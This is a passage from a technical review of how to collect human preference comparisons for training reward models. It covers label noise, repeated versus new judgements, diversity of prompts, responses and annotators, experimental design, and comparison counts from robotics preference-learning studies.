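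Some people may have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% concerned content that gave no basis for a preference, and that in another 32% the person had formed a preference on the spot. They attributed only 9% to confusion about the task or careless reading. These shares describe only ratings that changed a lot.

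Asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to find slips. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot responses, then secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one and asked why they had picked it. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on three

Repeated judgements take time that could have gone to new pairs. Suppose each pair has one right answer, either output is equally likely to be right beforehand, and a label is right 75% of the time. A perfect label would carry 1 bit of information. A label that is right with probability $q$ carries

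$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits, which is only 0.19 when $q = 0.75$. A developer who can afford three judgements has these options:

| Use of three judgements | Information |
|---|---|
| Three on one pair, keeping only the majority | 0.37 bits |
| Three on one pair, keeping the vote count | 0.45 bits |
| One on each of three new pairs | 0.57 bits |

The majority of three labels is right 84% of the time. Recording the vote count is better than recording only the majority, because a 3–0 vote is right 96% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 75%. Labeling new pairs is still best, because a second label on the same pair partly repeats the information in the first.

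This result depends on several assumptions. Slips have to be independent of one another and no more common on the new pairs. The new pairs must be as relevant as the old one and cost no more to judge, which can fail if producing an output is expensive. The reward model also has to combine what it learns from different pairs, because it never gets a reliable answer about any single one. (Fisher information counts three answers about one pair the same as three pairs with identical feature differences, so by that measure new pairs win only by varying the features.)

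### When to pay for repeats

Repeated labels are useful in a test set. If the labels are right 75% of the time, a perfect reward model will score 75%, and the developer can't tell whether the errors come from the model or the labels. Repeated labels help estimate how many come from the labels. If the developer only wants to know which of two reward models is better, however, labeling new pairs is still better under the same assumptions. A true accuracy gap of ten points appears as five with single labels and about seven with majorities of three. Three labels on one pair are therefore worth roughly as much as single labels on two pairs, but the same three labels could have covered three pairs.

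Contested questions need repeated judgements because they may have no right answer. Three judgements are too few to show how people are divided, since three labels on a pair that splits people 50–50 will all agree a quarter of the time. Distinguishing a 60–40 split from an even one takes about 100 people, which is practical only for a few important pairs. If the system is meant to serve one person, it should learn the differences between people rather than average them away as error.

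Repeats also help find careless annotators. Two people who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of pairs, while someone clicking at random will agree with either of them on 50%. A hundred shared pairs are usually enough to tell the difference. Background information about annotators is no substitute for repeats, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency.

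When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the majority's harm classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half. But somebody who calls everything harmful can also look very consistent, so the remaining ratings aren't necessarily better. The researchers left open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

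### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs in four public datasets. They then trained reward models on the results, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of labels were wrong.

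That summary is generous, because even random guessing keeps a large share of the best accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. If the best accuracy was 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it, and a reward model that kept 78.9% would be right only 55% of the time.

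Still, most of the models held up well, because random flips weaken a preference without reversing it as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If people prefer A 90% of the time and 30% of labels flip, A still wins in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of labels, and the score gap that fits the data falls from 2.2 to about 0.66. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities likewise moved towards 50%.

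The flips do slow learning. For a close pair, a 30% flip rate shrinks the signal to 40% of its size, so reaching the same precision takes about six times as many comparisons. Tens of thousands of comparisons may still be enough, but a few hundred from one short session probably won't be.

Label errors can also damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu repeated the experiment on one of the same datasets with two other models. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16% flips for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. If every gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by weakening the KL penalty, but real errors may not shrink them all equally.

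Wu also flipped 30% of labels, choosing the pairs by their score gap. Flipping labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping them on the pairs with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising because, under the Bradley–Terry model, either label is almost equally likely on a truly close pair. But a small score gap may not mean that people are undecided, and the result is a reason not to assume that errors on apparently close pairs are harmless.

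### Recording how strong a preference is

An annotator can give information about strength along with the choice, without judging the pair again. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed a way to use such information even when it is unreliable. Response time is one example, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The method works like this:

1. For each comparison, calculate the winner's score minus the loser's under the current reward model.
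2. Group comparisons for which the strength signal is comparable. With response times, a group might contain one annotator's answers, because some people read faster than others.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, and add a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model to make that ranking likely. The probability of the ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists.

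The dummy entry preserves the ordinary preference label, because a winner must score above its loser to rank above zero. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose an annotator strongly preferred the winner of one pair and slightly preferred the winner of another, and the reward model gives the pairs reward gaps of 1.5 and 0.5. The total Bradley–Terry loss is 0.68 whichever pair has the larger gap. The ResponseRank loss is 0.94 if the strong preference has the larger gap and 1.67 if the weak one does, so training favours giving the strong preference the larger gap.

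Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref. The best was agreement among the four annotators of each pair, which raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair, and at four each, 70 pairs require 280. The experiment does not show whether 280 different pairs, judged once each, would have done better.

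The signals that were easier to collect helped little, if at all. Asking annotators whether their preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators were also answering other questions while being timed. In simulations with informative response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data, so timing might still be useful with a simpler labelling form. A developer running a single session has to decide in advance whether to record response times, because they can't be recovered afterward.

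### Weighting the labels after collection

A developer with only one label per pair can still give some labels more influence than others. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tried this on 155,577 human-labelled pairs from Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two language models. They also had an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, label the same pairs, and its labels matched the human ones 68% of the time.

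That figure doesn't determine how accurate the judge is. If the judge's errors are independent of those in the human labels, the judge is right about 86% of the time when the labels are right 75% of the time, but only about 73% of the time when the labels are right 90% of the time.

Driss and colleagues gave each pair a weight that multiplies its loss, rather than trying to decide which labels were wrong. They then calculated how changing each weight would affect the trained reward model's loss on a small trusted set of comparisons. They raised the weights of pairs that reduced that loss, lowered the weights of pairs that increased it, and repeated the process.

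Weighting cut the loss on a separate test set from 0.6631 to 0.5572 when the trusted set was 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons. Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. The unweighted model improved on this by about 0.04 bits per comparison, and the weighted model by about 0.20. Some of the gain from weighting probably came from favouring technical prompts, so it doesn't show how many labels were wrong. When the researchers added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, weighting reduced their influence and almost always restored performance.

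Weighting also made the AI labels useful. Without it, a mixture of 45,000 human labels and 110,000 AI labels did no better than the human labels alone, but with weighting the mixture did best of all.

Driss and colleagues also tested putting the trusted comparisons straight into training. For each total number of technical comparisons they tried, the best result came from reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest. A developer who can't return to the annotators should therefore set aside some carefully checked comparisons before the session ends.

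## Diversity of prompts, responses and annotators

A reward model usually learns more from new pairs of responses than from repeated judgements of old ones. A pair can be new because the prompt is new, the two responses differ more from each other, other models wrote them, or another person judges them. A developer with a single session has to decide how much of each kind of variety to include before seeing any judgements, and a comparison used for one kind isn't available for another.

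### More prompts, or more responses to each

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested the trade-off on mathematics. From about 11,000 questions, they built two series of training sets for a reward model. In one series they used every question and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of them. The two series include sets of equal size, since 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both make 55,000 solutions.

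The paper tests each reward model by best-of-N, in which a language model writes N solutions to a new question and the one the reward model scores highest counts as the answer. Among training sets of equal size, those with more questions gave better results, and the gap was wider for N = 64 than for N = 4. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. The paper recommends collecting varied prompts first and extra responses second.

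However, the labels in this experiment record whether a solution is correct, so they aren't comparisons and don't depend on taste. Prompts may also matter more in mathematics than elsewhere. Knowing what makes a geometry proof correct is little help with a probability question, whereas a person who likes short summaries probably likes them for most posts.

Two tests outside mathematics gave similar results. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, found that policies improved as the number of unique prompts grew. Adding pairs by recombining the responses to a fixed set of 64,000 prompts brought no significant gain. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, reports similarly disappointing results from extra responses to repeated prompts.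 Neither result settles the question for human comparisons. The 64,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the responses, and recombined pairs partly repeat information in the original pairs.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, got the opposite result. They kept the total at 48,000 responses and compared 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, and 12,000 with four. They trained policies on the resulting rankings and scored the policies with a separate reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average score was 55.2 with two responses per prompt, 55.9 with three and 57.5 with four. Policies trained on fewer prompts with more responses each also did better when GPT-4 was the judge.

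Song and colleagues counted the budget in a way that favours long rankings. Each ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, so 12,000 rankings contain three times as many comparisons as 24,000 pairs. Longer lists are also more likely to include a very good response, and the extra responses came from two additional models. When they trained a policy only to imitate the top-ranked response, its score still rose from 54.6 to 56.1, so much of the benefit may have come from better examples to copy. A reward model ranked the responses, so the experiment also didn't test human preferences.

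Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, took the trade-off further. They also counted responses, had a reward model judge them, and kept only the best and worst response to each prompt for training. A second reward model then compared each trained policy with its starting point:

| Prompts used | Responses judged per prompt | Win rate |
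|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 57.1–57.9% |
| Half | 4 | 58.2% |
| A quarter | 8 | 58.0% |
| One in 64 | 128 | 52.9% |

Dropping half or even three quarters of the prompts did no harm here because the remaining pairs were more informative, but dropping nearly all of them was harmful. There still seems to be no clean test of this effect that trains a reward model on a fixed number of human comparisons.

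### Ten thousand comparisons, divided two ways

Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 comparisons, either one on each of 10,000 prompts or ten on each of 1,000 prompts, with new responses in every pair. The developer wants to know how much people value detail, which varies by prompt. Let the weight on detail have a standard deviation $\tau$ of 1 across prompts, a large spread in which people want more detail on some prompts and less on others.

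If the responses in every pair differ by one unit of detail and choices are close to even, each comparison contributes about 0.25 of Fisher information. The estimate of the average weight then has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{4}{n}$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts and $n$ the number of comparisons. The first term comes from the luck of which prompts the developer drew, and the second from the unpredictability of people's answers. Further comparisons on the same prompts reduce only the second term.

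| | 10,000 prompts, once each | 1,000 prompts, ten times each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average weight | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Share of the variation between sampled prompts that their own comparisons explain | 20% | 71% |
| Expected examples of a request that makes up 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

Spreading the comparisons across more prompts is clearly better for estimating the average. The second design is only as precise as about 3,600 comparisons on separate prompts, and it has a 37% chance of missing the rare request. But it estimates the weight on each of its 1,000 prompts well. It also lets the developer estimate how much prompts differ, whereas with one comparison per prompt this variation looks the same as noise in people's answers.

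A reward model has to score prompts it has never seen, so it is usually better to collect preferences on many different prompts than to collect many preferences on each of a few. Collecting more preferences per prompt makes sense for a product with a few fixed tasks.

When each new prompt takes a long time to read, it is better to collect several comparisons per prompt. Let $c$ be the time a new prompt adds divided by the time one comparison takes. For a given total time, the variance is lowest with about $2\sqrt{c}/\tau$ comparisons per prompt. If an annotator needs four minutes to read a document and one minute to compare two summaries of it, four comparisons per document are best. One comparison per prompt is best when a new prompt adds almost no time.

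### How different the two responses should be

The arithmetic assumed that every pair differed in the feature of interest, but two samples from the same language model often hardly differ. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) measured how much this matters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Six language models wrote the responses: three base models and a fine-tuned version of each. A gold reward model acted as the annotator and made more mistakes when two responses had similar scores. In the main experiments, each reward model trained on 40,000 of these simulated comparisons. It then picked the best of 500 new responses, and the gold model scored that response.

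To vary the difference within a pair, they generated ten responses to each prompt and ranked them with the gold model. "Similar" pairs contained the two middle responses, and "diversified" pairs contained the best and the worst. Reward models trained on similar pairs often failed to pick responses better than the language model's ordinary output, while those trained on diversified pairs did much better. Random pairs, the kind most developers collect, had score gaps close to those of the similar pairs.

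Labels are unreliable when the two responses are close in quality. In an example from Sun and colleagues, annotators label 67.5% of random pairs correctly, and 84.3% when the variance in response quality is ten times as large. Each label then carries about four times as much information about which response is better (0.37 bits instead of 0.09).

This is consistent with the Fisher calculation, in which even splits were the most informative for a fixed feature difference $x$. Two middling responses often split people because they are similar, in which case $x$ is small. An even split is far more informative when the responses have different strengths, such as one that is accurate but curt and one that is friendly but vague, because it shows how people trade one strength for the other.

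Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts. Some prompts get better responses than others, so responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score. These cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons on both datasets and with three types of reward model. They helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar. They helped much less with diversified pairs, but did no evident harm.

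It's doubtful that people could reliably compare responses to different prompts. The gold reward model can do so because it scores every response on one scale, but a person may have no answer to whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre letter of condolence. Even the gold model's scale is questionable, since comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to the scores for another. With human annotators, it is safer to apply the finding by making the responses to each prompt more varied.

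### Which models write the responses

One way to get varied responses is to generate them with several models. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes using Qwen models of different sizes and different sampling strategies, partly because varied responses are easier for annotators to judge.

When only two models write the responses, a reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of how good it is. If the stronger model also uses more headings, headings predict the label nearly as well as quality does, just as length stood in for accuracy in the earlier example. Using more models helps to break this link, because some strong models use few headings and some weak ones use many.

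*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests response diversity in an extreme setting where nobody judges the individual pairs. The response from the model with the better benchmark results counts as preferred, and a policy trains on the pairs by DPO. Drawing the responses from nine models instead of two improved the average score for three of the four policies tested. The gain from training grew from 0.55% to 1.45% for a small Qwen model and from 0.82% to 2.00% for a small Gemma model. Instruction following improved most consistently. Using more models reduced the bias, but a dataset with labels from an AI judge still did much better.

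Adding writers can also reduce coverage of the responses the reward model will eventually score, which are the trained policy's own outputs. If nine writers produce nothing like those outputs, the developer will have varied data about the wrong responses.

### How many people should judge

Annotators are a sample in the same way as prompts. Suppose people differ in how much they value detail, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer divides 10,000 comparisons equally among them. Replacing the number of prompts with the number of people in the variance formula gives:

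| Annotators | Comparisons each | Standard error of the average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |

More comparisons from the same ten people, however many, would not bring the error much below 0.16. Going from ten people to a hundred removes two thirds of that error, and adding another 900 reduces it much less. These reductions depend on the annotators resembling the people who will use the system. Recruiting a hundred people from one narrow group would mostly measure that group's preferences more precisely.

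Existing datasets vary widely in their number of annotators. *MixDPO* (2026) reports over 1,500 for PRISM and 3,196 for Community Alignment, whose creators both deliberately recruited broadly. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data came from about 115 people. That is a respectable number by the formula, but the released data don't record who judged which pair, so nobody can check whether a few annotators made most of the judgments.

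Careless annotators are hard to spot in a very large pool, because identifying one takes around a hundred shared pairs and each person may judge only ten. MultiPref is a reasonable compromise. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as having 227 people judge 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, with four judgements per pair. That averages about 184 judgements per person, enough for a rough check on most of them.

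### When people want different things

Averaging works badly when annotators have opposite preferences. Suppose 60% of comparisons come from people who prefer the shorter response with a weight of 1, and 40% from people who prefer the longer one just as strongly. Overall, the longer response wins 45% of the time, so the best-fitting weight on length is about −0.19. The reward model therefore gives length little weight, which matches none of the annotators' preferences.

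In an early study of this problem, *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of five sets of human comparisons and tested it on the others. The sets were the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, comparisons from WebGPT (a system that answers questions with the help of web searches) and OASST1 (a collection of assistant conversations). Training on one set could reduce accuracy on another, and the harmlessness set shifted the distribution of scores in the opposite direction from the other four.

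They then trained reward models on all five sets together. With 1.4 billion parameters, the mixed model was less accurate on every set than a model trained on that set alone. With 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the separate models on summaries, WebGPT and OASST1, and its accuracy dropped less on helpfulness and harmlessness than the small model's did. The larger model can probably infer from the prompt which kind of judgement applies, because a request for a summary looks different from a dangerous question. The prompt wouldn't provide this information when annotators disagree about the same prompt.

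Mixing also hurt calibration, even where accuracy did not fall. When a calibrated reward model gives responses an 80% chance of winning, they win about 80% of the time. Zeng and colleagues improved calibration by reweighting the five sources in each training batch, to help the model learn what the sources have in common. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, this left the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy almost unchanged (72.3% against 72.4%) and halved its average calibration error, from 2.8 to 1.4 percentage points. They then used each reward model to pick training examples for a policy. GPT-4 judged the policy from the reweighted model better than the one from plain mixing in 45% of comparisons, worse in 32% and tied in the rest. This difference is large for such a small change in calibration, so something else about the reweighted scores may explain part of it.

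### Pairs and prompts that add the wrong kind of variety

Two responses can look very different but teach nothing useful if they contain the same reasoning and only one has headings and bullet points, because the label then teaches formatting. *Every FLOP Counts* describes using such pairs deliberately to restore a particular format. The developers applied the DPO loss only to the formatting, which prevented training from penalising sound reasoning in the rejected response. An ordinary reward model scores the whole response, so it may learn to reward bullet points everywhere, even if the developer didn't intend that.

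Very easy pairs also provide little information, because the annotator's choice is nearly certain. The theory in Sun and colleagues' paper supports a similar caution, since its bound on the error in a score gap grows without limit as choices become certain. Their diversified pairs did well because the gap between the best and worst of ten samples from one model is still moderate. Pairing a frontier model's response with gibberish would produce a larger gap but provide much less information.

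Unusual prompts can also take the place of useful ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) added 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts to a general collection, then cut the total to about 61,000. With the same reward model, the policy's average score over a range of tasks fell from 62.8 to 62.4. The drop is small, and these were unlabelled prompts for training the policy, but when the number of comparisons is fixed, each one spent on an unusual prompt also leaves one fewer for the rest.

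Labels in one subject may not help much in another. Hou and colleagues trained some reward models with a label for every step of each mathematics solution, instead of one label for the whole solution. These models were consistently better at picking solutions to mathematics problems. Outside mathematics, the smaller model improved at programming and got worse at science questions, while the larger one did the reverse.

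### Preferences that the prompt states

Some conflicts disappear if the prompt makes clear what the person wants. A good reward model should rank the same two responses differently for a lawyer who asks for a precise definition of armed robbery and a teacher who needs to explain it to teenagers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this.

Each of its 1,097 items contains four responses to the same task, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that this response fits best of the four, and two paraphrases. The content of the four responses is meant to be equally good, so a reward model has to match the style to the prompt.

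Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best accuracy at picking the fitting response was 70.0% from a pair, where guessing would get 50%, and 49.3% from all four responses, where guessing would get 25%. If errors on different pairs were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would rank the fitting response above the other three only 34% of the time. Errors therefore seem to cluster, with some requests easy across all pairs and others very hard.

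Rewording the request often changed how models ranked the four responses. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, gave the same ranking under all three phrasings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, was about as accurate when asked to rank the responses directly, but gave the same ranking only 16% of the time.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked only a random 20% of the items, so some of the reward models' supposed errors may be reasonable judgements. The benchmark also can't show whether narrow training data caused the failures, since Zhou and Li tested finished reward models. But its construction suggests an easy way to add variety to a single session, which is to present the same two responses under two prompts, one favouring each response. A reward model that always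 scores the more formal response higher will get one of the two comparisons wrong, so training on such pairs pushes it to take the prompt into account.

### Spreading a batch before any answers arrive

Several methods plan the variety of a batch in advance, starting with the prompts. Qwen's developers sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them to balance diversity and complexity, so that common requests wouldn't fill the batch. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) selects for difficulty instead. It uses an existing reward model to score the current model's and GPT-4's responses to each prompt, and keeps the prompts on which the current model scores lower than GPT-4.

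Song and colleagues measured the variety of a set of prompts by its n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. The trained policies' scores rose roughly linearly with this measure. Song and colleagues also generated new prompts and used n-gram overlap to decide which to accept. This produced better policies than adding new prompts at random. All these methods change the proportions of different kinds of prompts as well as increasing their variety, so a developer who samples every tag equally may need to give common requests more weight in training to match what users ask.

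The next choice is which responses to show. Jinnai and Honda developed a method that uses extra computation instead of extra labels:

1. A language model writes up to 128 responses to each prompt.
2. A second model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity $u$ between two lists measures how alike the responses are.
3. For every possible pair $a, b$, the method calculates $\bar u(a) + \bar u(b) - \lambda\,u(a,b)$, where $\bar u$ is a response's average similarity to the others.
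4. The annotator judges the pair with the highest total.

The first two terms favour typical responses, which tend to be good, and the last term penalises pairs that are alike. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained policy beat its starting point 60.3% of the time, against 57–58% for random pairs with the same number of labels. With $\lambda = 0$, the win rate was 55.3%, so choosing two typical responses while ignoring how much they differed was worse than choosing at random. Under a second judge, the gain over random pairs with $\lambda = 1$ was smaller, 57.0% against about 56%. Labelling all 128 responses to every prompt raised the win rate under the first judge from 60.3% to 67.3% but took 64 times as many labels. All the labels came from a reward model. The method could also fail on prompts where most responses share the same mistake, because it treats typical responses as good.

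Optimal experimental design works on the pairs themselves. Besides the D-optimal criterion, which keeps the overall uncertainty about the weights small, the classical choices include G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty about any single score gap. Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate pairs of summaries. In 9,500 of them, one summary is both more accurate and longer, and in the other 500 the summaries differ only in accuracy. The budget is 400 comparisons, and choices are close to even:

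| Selection | Pairs that differ in both | Pairs that differ only in accuracy | Error in the accuracy weight | Error in the sum of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 380 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| D- or G-optimal | 200 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

An even split is best by both criteria here. The error in the accuracy weight falls by more than two thirds, though the estimate of the sum becomes slightly less precise. Matching that reduction in error with random selection would take about 4,000 comparisons.

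The evidence for such designs with language models is still mostly mathematical. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* proves an upper bound on how far the final choice of response falls short of the best one, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the approach to ranked lists and leaves tests on the reward models of language models to future work. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a design criterion whose guarantee depends on the problem's difficulty, so an easy problem needs fewer labels. Under its assumptions, the leading term of the guarantee is close to the best any method could achieve. The paper also tests its methods on real preference datasets.

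A design can only include pairs that exist. The example above works because 500 of the candidates separate accuracy from length. If the starting model's more accurate summaries were always longer, there would be no such pairs to select, and the developer would have to create some, for instance by asking a model to shorten the accurate summaries without losing any facts.

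## How many comparisons control and robotics tasks have needed

A developer can't work out from the theoretical bounds how many comparisons to collect, but experiments provide actual totals. The earliest totals for neural-network reward models come from simulated robots and video games, where researchers can score the trained policy with a programmed reward that they hid from it during training.

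### The counts from 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested reward learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running, hopping and keeping a pendulum upright. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared clips of one to two seconds. They took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour. On all eight tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the programmed reward.

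The evidence from people is thin, though. Each task had only one run with human labels, and an author did the labelling for two of the eight tasks. The other results average five runs, with labels from a script that always chose the clip with the higher programmed reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the script's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot. They did better there because the instructions asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which was a useful hint.

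With 1,400 scripted labels, the policies did slightly better than with the programmed reward. A learned reward function tends to reward any behaviour that usually comes before success, so it can guide a policy that hasn't succeeded yet.

Seven Atari games needed more labels and had mixed results. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, again for a single run each. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match or come close to training on the real score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, scripted labels never matched it. The policy trained on human labels failed to finish the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human labels worked better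 than training on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

The authors did all the labelling for behaviours that had no programmed reward. They used 900 comparisons for the backflip, 800 to make a two-legged robot run on one leg, and about 1,300 to make a car in Enduro keep level with the traffic.

None of these totals comes from a single session. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy and the rest showed the policy as it improved. Collecting labels only at the start gave poor results.

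### Why the count depends on the task

Older systems needed far fewer comparisons because their designers supplied the features. In 2012 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues worked on small problems and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons, partly because their reward model had to learn which aspects of the robot's motion mattered and how much.

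Christiano and colleagues' experiments took less than ten times as much human time as the older systems, however, because those systems asked people to judge whole sequences of behaviour. A longer clip provides more information than a short one, but less per frame. When the researchers reduced the clips to single frames, they concluded they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results, so a count of comparisons is hard to interpret without the clip length. People also spent a while working out what was happening in even the shortest clips. For clips above a certain length, the time people took grew in proportion to the length, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

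A scripted judge lowers the number of comparisons needed because it answers correctly however close the two clips are. Suppose the reward depends on two features, speed and height, and the learner only needs the trade-off between them, which we can draw as a direction on a page. Each answer from the script rules out every direction on one side of a line. After 100 random pairs, the directions still possible span about 3.6 degrees on average, and after 400 pairs about 0.9 degrees, so four times as many answers cut the error to a quarter. People answer close comparisons almost at random, so with them the same increase only halves the error.

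A script can also detect differences that people can't see. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found that people often saw no difference within the pairs the reward models were least certain about. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and, in the robot-arm tasks, chose half of all pairs at random.

*Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning outside language models. Fewer than half used human participants other than their own authors, and only 41% of the studies with participants included non-experts.

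### Starting from other tasks

Much of the later work builds on PEBBLE, a method from 2021. Its robot first explores without any reward, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, the learner rescores all its stored experience instead of discarding it. PEBBLE still used up to 50,000 scripted comparisons for one task in Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer.

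Hejna and Sadigh reduced this number by training the reward model on other tasks first. A reward model that has learned about opening windows and drawers should need few comparisons to learn about doors. They used a technique called meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the reward model's starting weights, $L_i$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons from earlier task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets is the weights after one step on that task. Minimising the sum finds starting weights from which a single step gives a low loss on the earlier tasks. For a new task, the learner collects a few comparisons, adapts the weights, and trains the policy for a while before collecting more. Each time, it adapts from $\psi$ again using all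 the comparisons so far, which worked better than continuing from the latest weights.

They pre-trained on ten tasks and tested on six others, using from 200 scripted comparisons for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. These budgets were a twentieth of the largest that PEBBLE had used for the same tasks. The policies reached nearly 100% success on almost all six test tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the same small budgets. On three tasks, halving the budget made almost no difference.

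The saving counts only comparisons about the new task. Pre-training used 1.5 million scripted comparisons, 6,000 for each of 25 variations of ten tasks. It saved 47,500 comparisons on the hardest new task, and even at that rate a developer would need to teach about 32 new tasks to save as many comparisons as pre-training used. If the earlier tasks already have programmed rewards, the pre-training labels take almost no effort to produce. If people have to provide them, the method makes sense only for someone who expects to teach many tasks.

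In small tests with people, one expert trained policies for four tasks. Counting skipped pairs, the expert used 36 comparisons for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for reaching with a simulated arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. PEBBLE couldn't learn to close the window from the same number of human answers. It did make progress on the door, which a robot can close by slamming its arm into it. Hejna and Sadigh thought that their pre-training had hindered the reward model on the door task.

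They also had four people teach the reaching task with 48 comparisons each. All four got better results than with PEBBLE, but performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the programmed reward. With so few answers, mistakes have little chance to average out.

On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with scripted labels came closer to the goal than PEBBLE's. In the reaching task, however, they stopped about 6 cm away on average, and the researchers had defined success as stopping within 2.5 cm of the goal.

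### Labelling bad behaviour for free

Most of what an untrained robot does is bad, and nobody needs to watch it to know that. Muslimani and Taylor used this fact to give the reward model a head start:

1. A robot acts at random and records 50,000 steps.
2. The learner labels every step with the lowest possible reward, usually zero.
3. The reward model trains to predict these labels, so it starts with low scores for aimless behaviour.
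4. The policy trains briefly on the same steps and produces new behaviour.
5. Only then does a person compare clips, and the clips show the new behaviour instead of the random steps.

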